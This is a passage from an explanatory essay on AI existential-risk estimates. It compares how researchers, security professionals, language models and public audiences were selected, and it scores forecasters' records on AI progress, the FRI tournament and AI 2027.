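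*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics and staff at frontier companies disagreed about whether it would lead to explosive growth. The interviewers chose people who worked at these companies or had published on AI that improves itself, so the high level of concern may partly reflect who studies the subject.

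National security professionals mostly chose their careers for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of those surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. Someone who put the risk at 1% could give that answer if they found even 1% too high, so the result doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also supported the survey.

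*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models didn't choose a career, but they were trained on human writing, which may over-represent people who worry about AI. Many were also trained on much the same text, so their answers aren't independent.

The table shows how widely the answers to roughly similar questions vary.

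| Group | How people came to be in it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Published at leading venues and replied | Median 5% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up (Forecasting Research Institute) | Invited because they disagreed with the concerned group | 0.12% by 2100 |
| Concerned experts in the follow-up (Forecasting Research Institute) | Invited because they disagreed with the sceptics | 20% by 2100 |
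| Harvard audience before the talk (Kestin and Soares) | Chose to attend a talk on AI risk | Median about 50% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Attended an event on existential risk | Median 25% by 2100, from any cause |

The highest estimate comes from the audience at a public talk, most of whom were not experts. Apparently, a group selected for its interest in the danger can give high estimates without any special knowledge, which is a reason to take seriously the case for discounting the field's estimates.

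### Who has forecast AI well so far?

We can also check track records, since we can score a forecast without knowing why the forecaster chose their career. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

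AI researchers also made some large mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

The 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. But experts overestimated climate technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.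 Experts may simply have expected faster technological change in general, which would have made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Some forecasters who worry about AI have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the 70% to 90% range that Todd quotes isn't an independent check, because it comes from their organisation's blog.

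Accuracy about AI's abilities is only partial evidence about catastrophe, because the risk depends on two things:

> chance of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

A good record of predicting AI capabilities mainly supports someone's view of whether very powerful AI will arrive. Suppose the sceptics in the follow-up had put the chance of that by 2100 at 30%. If they became certain it would arrive and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.4%, still far below the other group's 20%. Most of the disagreement would be about whether people could control such an AI and how governments and companies would respond, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about either.

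The two parts are somewhat related, though. If AI arrives sooner than expected, there is less time to make it safe, so forecasters who underestimated how fast capabilities would advance have some reason to raise their risk estimates too.

People can also misjudge AI's capabilities and still worry about its risks. Todd found that the public had underestimated AI progress about as badly as anyone, but *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

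In the tournament, the correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk was close to zero. That result covers all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI, so it can't rule out a link between accuracy about AI and beliefs about AI risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
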